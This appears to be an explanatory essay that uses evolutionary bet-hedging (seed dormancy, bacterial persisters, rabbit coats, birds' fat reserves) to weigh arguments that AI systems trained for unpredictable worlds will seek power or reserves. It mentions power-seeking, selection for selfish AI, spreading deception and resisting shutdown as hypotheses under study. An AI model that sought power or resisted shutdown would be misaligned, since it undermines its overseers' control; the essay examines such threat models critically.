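# Bet-hedging in lineages, motivation in individuals, and inferences to AI power-seeking

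## What bet-hedging is and why it enters arguments about AI

Bet-hedging, in evolutionary biology, is a strategy that gives up some average reproductive success in return for steadier success across generations, as when a desert plant leaves part of its seed dormant each year so that no single drought can finish off the whole line. The idea invites an argument about artificial intelligence, which runs in three steps:

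1. In unpredictable environments, natural selection favoured organisms that hedge.
2. Hedging is a way of keeping options open.
3. So AI systems trained for an unpredictable world will also keep their options open, by building up reserves or seeking power.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical treatment of idealised agents, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives its owner power because it is useful for many purposes, while a person under physical restraint has little power. Power-seeking then means acting to gain resources or control that would serve many different goals. An agent with many options open has power in this sense, so the step from "keeps its options open" to "seeks power" feels natural. The worry is that AI systems of this kind might gain power over people.

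The objection is that an evolved hedge belongs to a genotype, a heritable set of instructions that many individuals share, and exists only in how they do collectively over many generations. No individual has to hold reserves, have options, or want either, so on this view the hedge gives no reason to expect a trained AI system to want them.

### Genotypes, lineages and two kinds of average

A plant that lives for one year and reproduces without sex illustrates the difference between an individual and a lineage. Its genotype is the set of genetic instructions it inherits from its mother and passes on to its seeds. The individual is the plant itself, which experiences one year's weather and dies. The lineage is the succession of plants that carry the genotype over many generations, and it eventually experiences every kind of weather. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012) conclude in *Bet-hedging*, a review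 of the theory, that a lineage has to survive a wider range of conditions than any of its members experiences. The average success of an individual is therefore not enough to predict what will evolve.

That average is the arithmetic mean fitness, the ordinary average of offspring number over the possible conditions:

A = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …

Here w₁ is the number of offspring in condition 1 and p₁ is the probability of that condition. Geometric mean fitness is the nth root of the product of n generations' fitness:

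G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

Here x₁ is fitness in the first generation, x₂ in the second, and so on. Lineages grow according to G because reproduction is multiplicative, as Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) explain in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*. Brennan and Lo (2011) compare two types in *The Origin of Behavior*. One leaves 2 or 4 offspring with equal chances, the other always leaves 3, and both average 3. But a generation of 2 followed by a generation of 4 multiplies the first population by 8, while two generations of 3 multiply the second by 9. The geometric means are about 2.83 and 3.

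G never exceeds A, and the two are equal only if fitness does not vary between generations. With A held fixed, more variance means a lower G. In the extreme case, a single generation without offspring ends a lineage, even if its genotype was the fittest in every earlier generation, as Fox and Rauter point out in *Bet-hedging and the evolution of multiple mating* (2003). G measures growth, however, and should not be treated as a measure of safety. The genotype that grows fastest in the long run need not be the one most likely to survive to a given date, a distinction that *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (2025) makes in its title.

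Bet-hedging can be defined strictly using these two averages. It is a genotype's strategy that lowers the variance of its fitness across generations but also lowers its arithmetic mean fitness. Biologists often overlook the second condition. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* criticizes this widespread misuse and counts playing safe as bet-hedging only if it lowers the individual's own expected fitness. If it does not, playing safe is best for the individual, and Haaland and colleagues call it insurance instead.

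### The 60/40 example

Brennan, a law professor, and Lo, a financial economist, built their model to explain some puzzling choices that people and animals make. Its central case is simple enough to work out by hand.

Each individual chooses once in its life between action a and action b. In 60% of generations conditions are good, and an individual that chooses a leaves 3 offspring while one that chooses b leaves none. In the other 40% conditions are bad and the outcomes swap. Everyone in a generation faces the same conditions. An individual's behaviour is fully described by f, its probability of choosing a, and its offspring inherit the same f. The table gives offspring per individual, in a large population, for four values of f.

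| Genotype | Good generation | Bad generation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a (f = 1) | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Always b (f = 0) | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Even split (f = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60/40 mix (f = 0.6) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.56 | 1.53 |

An individual that wants as many offspring as possible on average does best to choose a, which gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, against 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for b. But a genotype whose bearers all choose a triples in every good generation and dies out in the first bad one. Its chance of lasting even ten generations is 0.6 to the tenth power, about 0.6%. Its expected size is still larger than that of the 60/40 mix throughout, and after ten generations it is about 357 descendants per founder, against about 85 for the mix. That average comes entirely from the roughly 1 in 165 histories in which all ten generations are good and each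 founder has 59,049 descendants, since the genotype is extinct in all the others.

The 60/40 mix never has a generation like that, in either direction. In good times the 60% of its bearers that chose a leave 3 each, so the population grows by a factor of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. In bad times the other 40% leave 3 each and the factor is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Good generations make up six tenths of the total, so long-run growth per generation is

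1.8^0.6 × 1.2^0.4 ≈ 1.53

and ten typical generations multiply the population about seventyfold.

For any f, the logarithm of the long-run growth factor is log 3 + 0.6 log f + 0.4 log(1 − f). This is greatest where 0.6/f = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.6. The best proportions therefore match the odds of the two conditions, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. This match depends on the all-or-nothing payoffs. With other offspring numbers, the best f can lie elsewhere between 0 and 1, or at one of the ends, in which case randomising does not evolve. An even split has constant fitness but still loses to the 60/40 mix, because removing the remaining variance lowers average offspring by more than the added steadiness makes up for.

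If an individual with the winning genotype happens to choose b, it can expect 1.2 offspring where it might have expected 1.8, at least when offspring are counted in absolute numbers rather than relative to the average of its generation. It has bet everything on one outcome, and after its one decision it has no options left. The hedge exists only because its relatives chose differently.

Words such as "choose" and "bet" are figurative here. Brennan and Lo say that they ascribe "no intelligence or volition" to the behaviour, and that their results hold for creatures without a central nervous system. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, Brennan and Lo (2012) call the individuals "mindless" and simulate five types, starting with ten individuals of each. They nest either in a valley that floods when it rains or on a plateau that bakes when it is sunny, and the chance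 of sun is 75%. The type that always nests in the valley outgrows the rest for thirteen generations and reaches almost 16 million, while the 75/25 type, which nests in the valley 75% of the time, numbers about 31,000. Rain wipes out the valley-nesters in the fourteenth generation, and by the twenty-fifth the 75/25 type numbers 174 million. The data from the first thirteen generations would have led an observer to pick the wrong genotype as the eventual winner.

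### Risks that strike everyone at once

The example works only because all members of a generation face the same conditions. A risk that hits all bearers of a genotype together, such as a drought or a flood, is an aggregate risk (Brennan and Lo call it "systematic"). A risk that strikes each individual independently, such as a chance meeting with a predator, is idiosyncratic.

Suppose the 60/40 odds apply to each individual separately. In a large population, about 60% of those that choose a will then succeed in every generation. "Always a" grows 1.8-fold per generation with almost no risk of extinction, while the 60/40 mix grows only 1.56-fold, so selection no longer favors hedging. Brennan and Lo show that in their model, whenever risk is purely idiosyncratic, the best f is 0 or 1, whichever gives the individual more offspring on average. The same behavior is then best for both the individual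 and the genotype.

Starrfelt and Kokko make a related point with a bird that can lay two eggs in one nest or one in each of two nests. If each nest floods with a probability of one half, independently of the others, a mother can expect one surviving chick either way, but her results vary less with two nests. Using two nests resembles bet-hedging but fails the strict definition, because it doesn't lower her average. If a second nest reduced that average even slightly, its advantage could vanish, because the genotype's eggs are already spread over the nests of all the other birds that carry it.

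This counts against the first step of the inference as stated, because unpredictability alone does not favour hedging. The unpredictable events must affect many bearers of a genotype at once, and they must harm individuals with different kinds of behaviour in different generations, severely enough to matter.

It also bears on an old dispute about the level of selection, which is the kind of unit (gene, individual, lineage or group) whose differences in success explain a trait. The b-choosers do worse on average than the a-choosers around them, so differences in success between individuals cannot explain why b survives, but differences in growth between genotypes can. Cooper and Kaplan (1982), whom Brennan and Lo cite, described this kind of randomising as a form of altruism, in which individuals give up fitness for the sake of the population. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic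 Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) argues instead that individuals whose risks correlate will look like a group under selection even if each acts independently and mindlessly. On that reading, individuals in the 60/40 population are not making sacrifices for others.

### Two ways to hedge

The 60/40 mix is diversified bet-hedging, in which one genotype produces different kinds of individuals so that no single condition destroys them all. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual follows a low-risk strategy and does moderately well in all conditions. Starrfelt and Kokko compare the two using an example from Seger and Brockmann (1987), in which wet and dry years are equally likely and fitness is given on an arbitrary scale.

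| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| Generalist (conservative) | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Diversified | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean of the four but still replaces both specialists in the long run. The diversified genotype, 44% of whose seeds grow into the dry-year form and the rest into the wet-year form, replaces the other three. According to Haaland and colleagues, conservative hedging reduces the variance of each individual's success, while diversified hedging reduces the correlation between individuals' success, so that they do not all fail together. Starrfelt and Kokko regard the two as ends of a continuum.

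The difference matters considerably for the argument about AI. A diversified genotype produces specialists, each of which will do badly in the wrong year, so none of the plants is cautious. With a conservative genotype, every plant can loosely be called cautious, because each one has the trait that saves the lineage. The generalist is therefore a better starting point for defending the inference than the 60/40 mix.

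Even the generalist does not keep options open in the sense that economists and AI researchers have in mind. Option value is the value to an agent of being able to choose later, after learning more. No plant in the rainfall example learns anything or chooses later, because none of the four genotypes can adjust its development to the year's rainfall. The second step of the inference therefore wrongly equates surviving whatever happens with being able to decide after learning what has happened.

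### Training, and who makes the argument

AI developers train neural networks by adjusting their parameters, the numbers on which a network's behaviour depends, rather than by breeding networks in this way. A large model has billions of parameters. In gradient training, a program runs the network on a batch of examples or tasks, scores the results, works out which small change to each parameter would improve the score, and shifts all the parameters slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times. The score may be a loss to lower, such as the error in predicting the next word of a text, or a reward to raise, such as a mark for completing a task. Training on rewards is called reinforcement learning. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical objective of reinforcement learning as a policy (a rule for choosing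 actions) that maximises expected reward. An expected reward is an arithmetic mean. The basic procedure changes one set of parameters in place, with no offspring and no extinctions.

No author appears to have defended all three steps of the inference together, though some have defended parts of it. Lehman and colleagues describe lineages as bets on the nature of the future, some of which are eliminated over time, and contrast this with the way engineers train machines. They conclude that machine learning could borrow from evolution to become more robust to situations nobody foresaw, but they do not predict that the resulting systems would hoard resources.

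Others move from selection to what agents in general are like. *some existing selection theorems*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, lists results of this type. One is the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that maximises the long-run growth of a gambler's wealth and is the financial counterpart of geometric mean fitness. A forum post entitled *local memes against geometric rationality* suggests that natural selection might favour individuals who reason geometrically, and points to people's risk aversion and probability matching. This is the step from lineage to individual, applied to humans. The post calls the question empirical and acknowledges that it is not based on a deep study of the data.

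The source that comes closest to holding this view may be *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It imagines a tribe that must settle either in gardens that give a fitness of 10 in 99% of cases and 0 in the rest, or on a heath that always gives 1.1. The gardens give far higher fitness on average, but only the heath-dwellers last. The post treats bet-hedging as the cleanest example of selection that is in effect far-sighted, favouring what succeeds over many generations even where it lowers individuals' fitness somewhat, and aims to apply the theory to the inner workings of neural networks. But it draws no conclusion about power. If anything, the loss of individual fitness supports the objection, since a hedge that disadvantages individuals is a poor guide to what they pursue.

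Lineage-level growth also appears in the formal theory of AI. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that have something like offspring. They design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each lineage receives. Long-run success in the model depends on a "lineage exponent", a geometric mean across generations of the average fitness of a system's descendants. Harris uses the model to study whether fitness rises and whether deception spreads, but does not discuss hedging and finds it unhelpful in this context to attribute intentions to the programs.

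Existing evolutionary arguments for power-hungry AI rest on competition. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection and that selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich dispute this in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), using the example of domestic animals. Genes for docility spread in a herd because breeders prefer docile animals. Those genes are "selfish replicators" in the technical sense, like any others, but this doesn't imply that the cow is selfish or driven to dominate.

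## The view that bet-hedging shows nothing about what individuals want

What is true of a docile cow's genes need not be true of the cow. The objection to reading motives into bet-hedging makes the same point about risk: a genotype can spread its risk very well although no plant, fly or bacterium that carries it is spreading anything. At its strongest, the objection consists of four claims:

1. The unit that hedges is the genotype.
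2. The individuals that carry out the hedge often have fewer options than others of their kind.
3. The mechanism can be a random switch in development, with no representation of risk anywhere in the organism.
4. Some individuals can expect fewer offspring than they might have had, and the genotype persists as a result.

Biologists have argued for all four claims on grounds unrelated to AI. The biology alone does not establish the further conclusion that bet-hedging gives no reason to expect AI systems to keep their options open.

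### The genotype as the unit that hedges

The first claim is the safest, because it is close to a definition. *Seasonality and competition select for variable germination behavior in perennials* (ten Brink, Haaland and colleagues, 2023) describes bet-hedging as "a genotype-level strategy" and treats seed dormancy as its archetype. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) applies the same idea in a game whose players are lineages, rather than organisms as is usual in evolutionary game theory. Two lineages compete for one niche through the same run of good and bad years. A lineage wins if it survives and its rival either grows less or goes extinct. Its strategy is the set of probabilities with which its members take one form or another. The organisms have no payoffs. If both lineages follow the strategy with the highest long-run growth, neither can improve its chances by changing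 strategy, and this holds for any number of generations as long as the risk of extinction is low.

A model of this kind calculates which lineages win without representing organisms' aims, so it cannot show that organisms have none. The way different hedges interact gives the view better support. According to ten Brink and colleagues, when the relatives in a lineage already differ enough that they do not all fail together, there is less need for other hedges that carry disadvantages, such as offspring that cope with any conditions but compete poorly. Variety among relatives can therefore replace caution in each of them. This is nearly the reverse of what the inference to AI requires, because selection favors individual caution least in the lineages that diversify best.

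Conservative bet-hedging fits the claim less well. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) distinguishes a way of being a generalist that individuals use from one that genotypes use. But *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* classes conservative hedging, too, as a genotype-level strategy, even though every individual with the genotype shows the cautious trait. The biologist Alan Grafen goes further than most and holds that a genotype's bearers do not collectively make decisions. If he is right, "strategy" is only a figure of speech at that level.

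### Dormant seeds and bacteria that do not grow

Biologists first proposed bet-hedging to explain why some seeds of annual plants fail to germinate. The model comes from Cohen's 1966 paper *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, and a simple version of it needs only three quantities. Each year a fraction g of a genotype's seeds germinates, and each of those seeds yields Y new ones, where Y depends on the weather. The rest stay in the soil, where each survives to the next year with probability s. The number of seeds then changes each year by the factor

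λ = gY + (1 − g)s

Suppose that half of all years are good, with Y = 10, that nothing survives above ground in the other half, and that 90% of dormant seeds last the year. If every seed germinates, the number of seeds rises tenfold in a good year, but the first bad year finishes the line. If p is the probability of a good year, the germination fraction that gives the fastest long-run growth is

g = (pY − s)/(Y − s)

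which comes to about 45% here. The number of seeds then grows fivefold in good years and halves in bad ones, so that it multiplies by about 1.57 in a typical year. Its arithmetic mean is 2.7, against 5 if every seed germinated. The more productive the good years are, the closer the best fraction comes to p itself.

The second claim depends on the position of a single dormant seed. On average, it leaves 0.9 seeds next year, compared with 5 for a seed that germinates. It cannot grow, flower or set seed this season, whatever the weather. It has less power, in the AI literature's sense, than the seedling next to it.

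A dormant seed would be waiting, and so keeping an option open, if it germinated once it had detected good conditions. Adondakis and Venable (2004), in *Dormancy and germination in a guild of sonoran desert annuals*, tested something close to this. They exposed seeds of eight species to combinations of summer temperature and rainfall, followed by conditions typical of the early, middle or late germination season, and repeated the trials at different dates across the season. Many viable seeds would not germinate under any combination, so they were not waiting for a better signal among those tested.

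Other seeds do respond to signals. Plants can time their germination to match favourable conditions, spread it to reduce risk, or combine the two, and Gremer, Kimball and Venable examine all three possibilities in twelve species in *Within‐ and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*. To the extent that a seed reacts to a cue that predicts a good season, it has a very simple version of what economists call option value. Biologists call responding to such cues predictive germination and distinguish it from bet-hedging. The same seed can do both, so it is hard to tell from its dormancy alone whether it has given up an option or kept one.

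The best-known field evidence comes from the Sonoran Desert in Arizona (Venable 2007, *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals*). Cohen's theory predicts that a smaller fraction of seeds should germinate in species whose reproduction varies more from year to year. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* summarises 21 years of records from its site at Tumamoc. Rainfall in the growing season drives the variation, and some species are much more sensitive to it than others. The sensitive species have lower germination fractions, as predicted. This is a comparison between species, which may differ in other ways too. But Tal and Tran also cite later work by Gremer and Venable (2014), in which delayed germination in desert winter annuals met the criteria for adaptive bet-hedging.

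Seed dormancy is not in itself proof of bet-hedging. In *Bet hedging is not sufficient to explain intraspecific variation in germination patterns*, Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2022) studied 20 populations of another plant, the winter annual *Clarkia xantiana*, whose reproductive success varies greatly between years. They used 15 years of demographic records and three years of germination experiments in the field. Delayed germination raised long-term fitness in only 7 of the 20 populations. The best germination fractions according to their model were two to five times higher than the real ones, so the plants kept far more seed dormant than hedging could justify. Populations that faced greater risks did not keep more seed dormant. The model's omission of competition between plants may partly explain the mismatch, since competition changes how widely germination spreads in the simulations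 of ten Brink and colleagues.

Bacteria are the other standard example. In many strains, a small part of the population consists of persisters, which have the same genes as the other cells but grow slowly and are less likely to die under stress, such as exposure to an antibiotic. When food is plentiful, a persister hardly multiplies while its neighbours do. Browning and Hamis (2025), in *Phenotypic heterogeneity in temporally fluctuating environments*, work out when a population benefits from having such cells. In one of their examples, normal cells grow at an average rate of 1 per hour with large fluctuations, and dormant cells grow at 0.3 with small ones. Fluctuations reduce long-run growth by half their variance, so a population of only normal cells has an effective rate of 0.5. A population that is about 32% dormant reaches 0.56, or 12% more, even though its average rate before that deduction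 is lower, at roughly 0.78 instead of 1. Mutants of *E. coli* that produce many persisters do well where stress is frequent but can lose out to ordinary strains where it is rare.

The second claim needs the word "often" because some bet-hedging may give the individual more options. Tal and Tran list squirrels that hoard nuts for a winter of unknown length as a possible behavioural form of bet-hedging, and a squirrel with a full store has more options in January than one without. The fat reserves of small birds raise the same difficulty. Dormancy is a good case for the objection because it reduces the individual's options, but the definition of bet-hedging doesn't require a hedge to do so.

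### Chance as the mechanism

In *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, Cooper (2013) uses an imaginary population of rabbits to explain why a lineage should leave anything to chance. White coats are better camouflage in snowy winters and dark coats in snowless ones, and no rabbit can tell in advance which kind of winter is coming. The population grows fastest if it enters every winter with the right proportions of white and dark rabbits. Ordinary inheritance would not maintain those proportions. If some rabbits had genes for white coats and others had genes for dark coats, each winter would change the proportions, and the next generation would start from the wrong mix.

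Cooper and Kaplan's 1982 solution is adaptive coin-flipping. All the rabbits have the same genes for coat colour, and those genes fix only the probability of each colour. A chance event during development then decides each animal's colour separately, so every generation starts again from the same mix. Selection can adjust the probability over time in response to unpredictable winters, but each rabbit gets only one outcome, and no part of it registers that winters are unpredictable.

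A laboratory experiment shows that bet-hedging can arise from a simple mechanism. *Experimental evolution of bet hedging* (Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues, 2009) describes twelve lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, founded from a single genotype and grown alternately in still and shaken flasks for up to 16 rounds. To get through a round, a line had to produce a colony that looked different from the one that had started the round. The experimenters then discarded the common type and started the next round from a single colony of the new type. Most lines produced the new type through a fresh mutation each time. In two lines, a genotype evolved whose cells switched at random between having and lacking a sugary capsule, so it formed both opaque and translucent colonies without further mutation. Both lines kept switching for the remaining seven rounds. None of the control lines,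 in which the experimenters always selected the original colony type, evolved switching.

Beaumont and colleagues then put one of the switching genotypes through the same regime again, but no longer counted switched colonies as new. New mutants drove it to extinction every time, so it had lasted because it switched, not because it grew faster than its rivals. Sequencing revealed nine mutations that separated the genotype from the original ancestor. The last one changed a single amino acid in an enzyme that helps make arginine, a component of proteins, and pyrimidines, which are components of DNA. Adding this mutation to the genotype's immediate ancestor made the bacteria switch, and reversing it in the switching genotype stopped the switching. It is hard to see how a small fault in basic metabolism could represent risk.

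Whether switching evolved also depended on a population's history. When the team reran one round of the experiment, switching evolved in 3 of 36 populations that started from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 that started from the original one. The mutation caused switching in the original ancestor too, but it slowed growth there, whereas it sped up growth in the later genotype. Switching therefore first spread because its bearers grew better in their current flask, and only later also helped the lineage survive changes in the selection rule.

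The experiment is strong evidence about mechanism and weaker evidence about how often hedging evolves in nature. Each round started from a single colony, so switching cells never competed for long with faster-growing cells that did not switch. Beaumont and colleagues say the switching cells would have lost a longer competition. They name a natural counterpart to the experiment, an immune system that attacks whichever form of a microbe is common. But ten of the twelve lines survived without a hedge, even though the experiment's rules heavily rewarded having one.

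Animals with nervous systems may also be products of bet-hedging. Individual fruit flies differ strikingly in how much they like light and warmth. In *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila may reflect an adaptive bet‐hedging strategy*, Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015) use a model fed with real weather data to argue that this variety may be a genotype's hedge against changing temperatures. If they are right, flies support the objection better than seeds do. A fly that seeks out warmth wants warmth, in whatever sense flies have preferences, and not a spread of risk. The risk is spread only across flies with different preferences, so studying one fly's behaviour, however closely, would not reveal the hedge.

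It is less certain how random such switches are. Balaban and others (2004) described bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch, a change in a cell's state without a change in its genes. Browning and Hamis distinguish two routes into that state. Some cells become persisters passively, whatever their surroundings, perhaps because the activity of a gene happens to drift above a threshold. Others do so actively, when stress sets off a chemical alarm inside the cell. These cells are reacting to something, so the coin is a poor comparison. Chance may not be the whole explanation in yeast either, since *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* links the amount of a protective substance in a cell to the cell's age. These findings do little to weaken the objection. The rest of its third claim holds without the word "random", because a cell that shuts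 down under stress, or as it gets older, still has nothing in it that compares risks.

### The losers of the gamble

Cooper changes the rabbit example slightly to show that a trait can survive although it is worse for its bearers. Snowy and snowless winters are equally common. White rabbits triple in number in a snowy winter and hold steady in a snowless one. Dark rabbits now only double in a snowless winter and hold steady in a snowy one. The results over ten years, five of each kind, are these:

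| Population | Average growth factor per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All white | 2 | 243-fold |
| All dark | 1.5 | 32-fold |
| 75% white, 25% dark | 1.875 | 298-fold |

A dark rabbit has 1.5 expected successors and a white one has 2, yet a genotype that makes a quarter of its rabbits dark outgrows one that makes them all white. Cooper calls the dark rabbits "the losers of a forced gamble" and considers their position a form of altruism that does not depend on kinship, reciprocity or group selection. A "selfish" mutant genotype that made all its rabbits white would spare them the gamble, but it could not take over the population.

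Altruism may be the wrong word, because the dark rabbit gave nothing up. It never had a choice, and before its coat developed it had the same prospects as every other rabbit with the same genes. The size of the loss also depends on counting offspring in absolute numbers. Some switches may also leave no individual worse off. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, populations that began with mostly capsulated cells did not differ significantly in fitness from those that began with mostly bare ones.

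If rabbits wanted the highest average number of descendants and could choose their coats, they would all choose white, just as individuals with that aim would all choose action a in the 60/40 example. The hedge would then disappear, so the lineage's strategy works only as long as its members do not or cannot act on that aim. Anyone who inferred the rabbits' desires from the success of their genotype would be wrong about at least the dark quarter of the population.

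### How much of this biologists have shown

Most proposed cases of bet-hedging rest on thin evidence. According to Salleh's (2011) news report *Bet-hedging 'key to natural selection'*, the biologist Andrew Simons reviewed 100 papers that reported bet-hedging in organisms from microbes to reptiles, and only 12 showed that the trait was adaptive. Simons still expects bet-hedging to evolve wherever conditions are unpredictable, and he wants biologists to test for it properly.

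His standard has six levels. The first is a description of a trait that might be a hedge. The second requires measurements of how variable the relevant conditions are, the third requires evidence that the variation among individuals has a genetic basis, and the fourth requires evidence that this variation affects their fitness. The fifth requires an experiment in which the trait raises geometric mean fitness under fluctuating conditions. The sixth requires the amount of variation among the organisms to match the theoretical optimum. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, a later study of fruit flies and light, sets out these levels and claims only the first three. Its fly strains, from Finland and Kenya, differed in how variable their preferences were, as one might expect from their climates, but the effect of those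 preferences on survival remains speculative. *Clarkia* does poorly at the sixth level because its observed germination fractions were nowhere near the predicted ones.

Bet-hedging is hard to identify partly because other processes produce the same kinds of variation. Tal and Tran point out that a population can be diverse because its members have different genes, each suited to different conditions, and that genetically identical cells can also specialise in a stable environment. The yeast study therefore recommends tests on genetically identical lines. Variation in seed form is not a sure sign of bet-hedging either. Theory predicts less bet-hedging in long-lived plants, but a survey of the flora of the south-eastern United States, which ten Brink and colleagues cite, found no detectable difference between annuals and perennials in how often they produce distinct types of seed.

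This shortage of evidence weakens the inference to AI more than the objection. The inference starts from the premise that natural selection favoured organisms that hedge, and if only a dozen papers in a hundred show this, the premise needs much more support. A few clear cases are enough for the objection, which only has to show that a lineage can hedge without any of its members wanting to.

### From seeds to AI systems

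These biologists were not writing about AI and did not say what would count as a genotype in an AI system. The nearest equivalent may be the parameters of a trained model, which many running copies share. A diversified hedge would then consist of copies that behave differently, and no single copy would need to collect resources or protect itself from shutdown. If AI developers found such variation among copies, it would resemble the variation among a plant's seeds more than it would resemble a plan.

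The claim that bet-hedging does not require motives is well supported, but the objection makes the stronger claim that bet-hedging shows nothing about motives. This implies that individuals in hedging lineages are no more likely than others to value reserves or options. Squirrels and conservative generalists give some reason to doubt that, though nobody appears to have counted the cases on either side. The clearest examples of bet-hedging are seeds and bacteria, which could not have had motives. They therefore cannot show how the same pressures affect a creature that can learn, plan and store food, and an AI agent has more in common with that creature than with a seed.

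## The view that unpredictable conditions also make individuals keep reserves

The strongest biological reply to the objection comes from small birds, which can learn, remember places and store food, and many of which spend the winter where a few bad days can kill them. Someone who makes this reply can grant that a dormant seed wants nothing, and still argue that unpredictable conditions also produced individuals that store, wait and avoid risks. On this view, ordinary selection was enough to produce them, because cautious individuals left more offspring on average than bold ones. Such caution is insurance, not bet-hedging. It belongs to the individual, whose own survival depends on the reserve it carries.

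### The small bird in winter

A tit that weighs 15 grams has a large surface for its size and loses heat fast, so on a winter night it burns far more energy per gram than a bird ten times as heavy. It survives the night on stored fat, but it carries less than it could because extra weight makes it easier to catch. Brodin (2025) explains in *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* that sparrowhawks attack at high speed, and a heavier bird takes off and turns more slowly. Biologists call the balance between the risk of starving and the risk of being caught the starvation-predation trade-off. The best weight is the one at which the two risks together are smallest.

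Pesticides wiped out sparrowhawks across much of central and eastern England in the late 1950s. In Wytham Woods near Oxford, where ornithologists had weighed great tits since 1947, the tits then gained an average of 0.9 grams, about 5% of their lean weight. They lost it again when the hawks recovered in the 1970s. The ornithologists had caught many birds repeatedly, so they could tell that individuals had grown heavier and that selection had not simply replaced light birds with heavy ones. Great tits in regions where sparrowhawks survived showed no such change.

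Uncertainty about food has the opposite effect and raises birds' weight. Subordinate willow tits, which must wait for the dominant birds in their flock to feed, carry about half a gram more fat than the dominants. When Ekman and Lilliendahl removed the dominants, the subordinates slimmed down to the level the dominants had kept. *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans* (Nettle, Andrews and Bateson, 2016) describes a cleaner case, in which captive greenfinches received the same total amount of food but at unpredictable times of day. Ten of the eleven birds gained weight. Haaland and colleagues cite *Great Tit Fat Reserves under Unpredictable Temperatures* (Bednekoff, Biebach and Krebs, 1994) as evidence that small birds also store more fat when temperatures vary more. That experiment kept great tits at a steady 8.5°C in one treatment and let the temperature swing between 1.5°C and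 15.5°C in the other.

A model in the same paper by Nettle and colleagues shows why. An animal burns one unit of energy per period. It is certain to starve with no reserves, has an even chance of starving with one unit, and is safe with two or more. Each extra unit of weight adds 1% to its risk of dying in some other way. If an animal with two units finds no food, it drops to one and has an even chance of starving, which a third unit would have prevented. Looking one period ahead, the third unit is worth carrying if the chance of finding no food exceeds about 2%, since half of 2% equals the 1% risk added by the extra weight.

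The full calculation works backwards through a hundred periods to find the policy with the best chance of long-term survival. If food is certain, the animal should eat only when its reserves have fallen to 2 units. This threshold rises to 4 units if it finds food 80% of the time, and to 7 if it finds food only 40% of the time. So uncertainty raises the reserve, but only to a definite level, above which the animal should stop eating and burn off some of its reserves.

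Real birds appear to follow a policy of this kind. Gosler, in *Strategy and constraint in the winter fattening response to temperature*, concludes from theory, correlations and experiments that great tits optimise their fat rather than maximise it. It is less certain which disadvantage of fat sets the limit. According to Brodin (2001), in *Mass-dependent predation and metabolic expenditure in wintering birds*, recent experiments had found that extra weight only slightly increases the risk from predators but greatly increases the energy a bird burns. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence from the tits of Wytham, but on either account fat has a serious disadvantage and the bird carries much less of it than it could.

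### Telling insurance from bet-hedging

A bird may carry extra fat as insurance or as bet-hedging, and it looks the same either way. The fat can be bet-hedging only if carrying it lowers the bird's arithmetic mean fitness, whereas insurance raises it.

Haaland and colleagues apply this test to a model of a single trait, such as the amount of fat or the date of laying eggs. Fitness peaks at one value of the trait and falls away on both sides, steeply on one and gently on the other. An individual that could hit its target exactly would aim for the peak. But development is imprecise, and individuals with the same genes end up scattered around the target. Since an error towards the steep side does more damage than an equal error towards the gentle side, a genotype does better on average if its bearers aim a little way down the gentle slope. The distance from the peak is a safety margin. For a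 fitness curve whose width is 1, the best margin grows with the scatter as follows:

| Spread of individuals around the target | Best safety margin |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.153 |
| 1.5 | 0.297 |
| 2 | 0.458 |

When the spread is four times as large, the margin needed is about ten times as large. Keeping this margin is not bet-hedging, because conditions in this part of the model are the same in every generation and the margin raises the arithmetic mean.

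The model then lets the peak move between generations, so the target with the best arithmetic mean fitness can differ from the one with the best geometric mean fitness. Any extra shift towards caution that only the geometric mean favours must be conservative bet-hedging. Haaland and colleagues put this extra shift at 27% at most, when the fluctuations are mild, and at only 1.6% when they are largest. Large fluctuations favour diversified genotypes, which have less need of individual caution. The extra shift is bigger if something prevents a genotype from producing varied individuals. This is one model with one trait, but it suggests that much of the caution biologists see in individuals would have evolved without bet-hedging.

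Lof and others modelled laying dates in great tits, whose chicks need a short glut of food that comes earlier in some years than in others. Expected fitness was highest when the birds bred somewhat off the expected food peak, on the side where fitness falls less steeply. Fitness often varied least near the same dates, so bet-hedging would have changed the laying date little.

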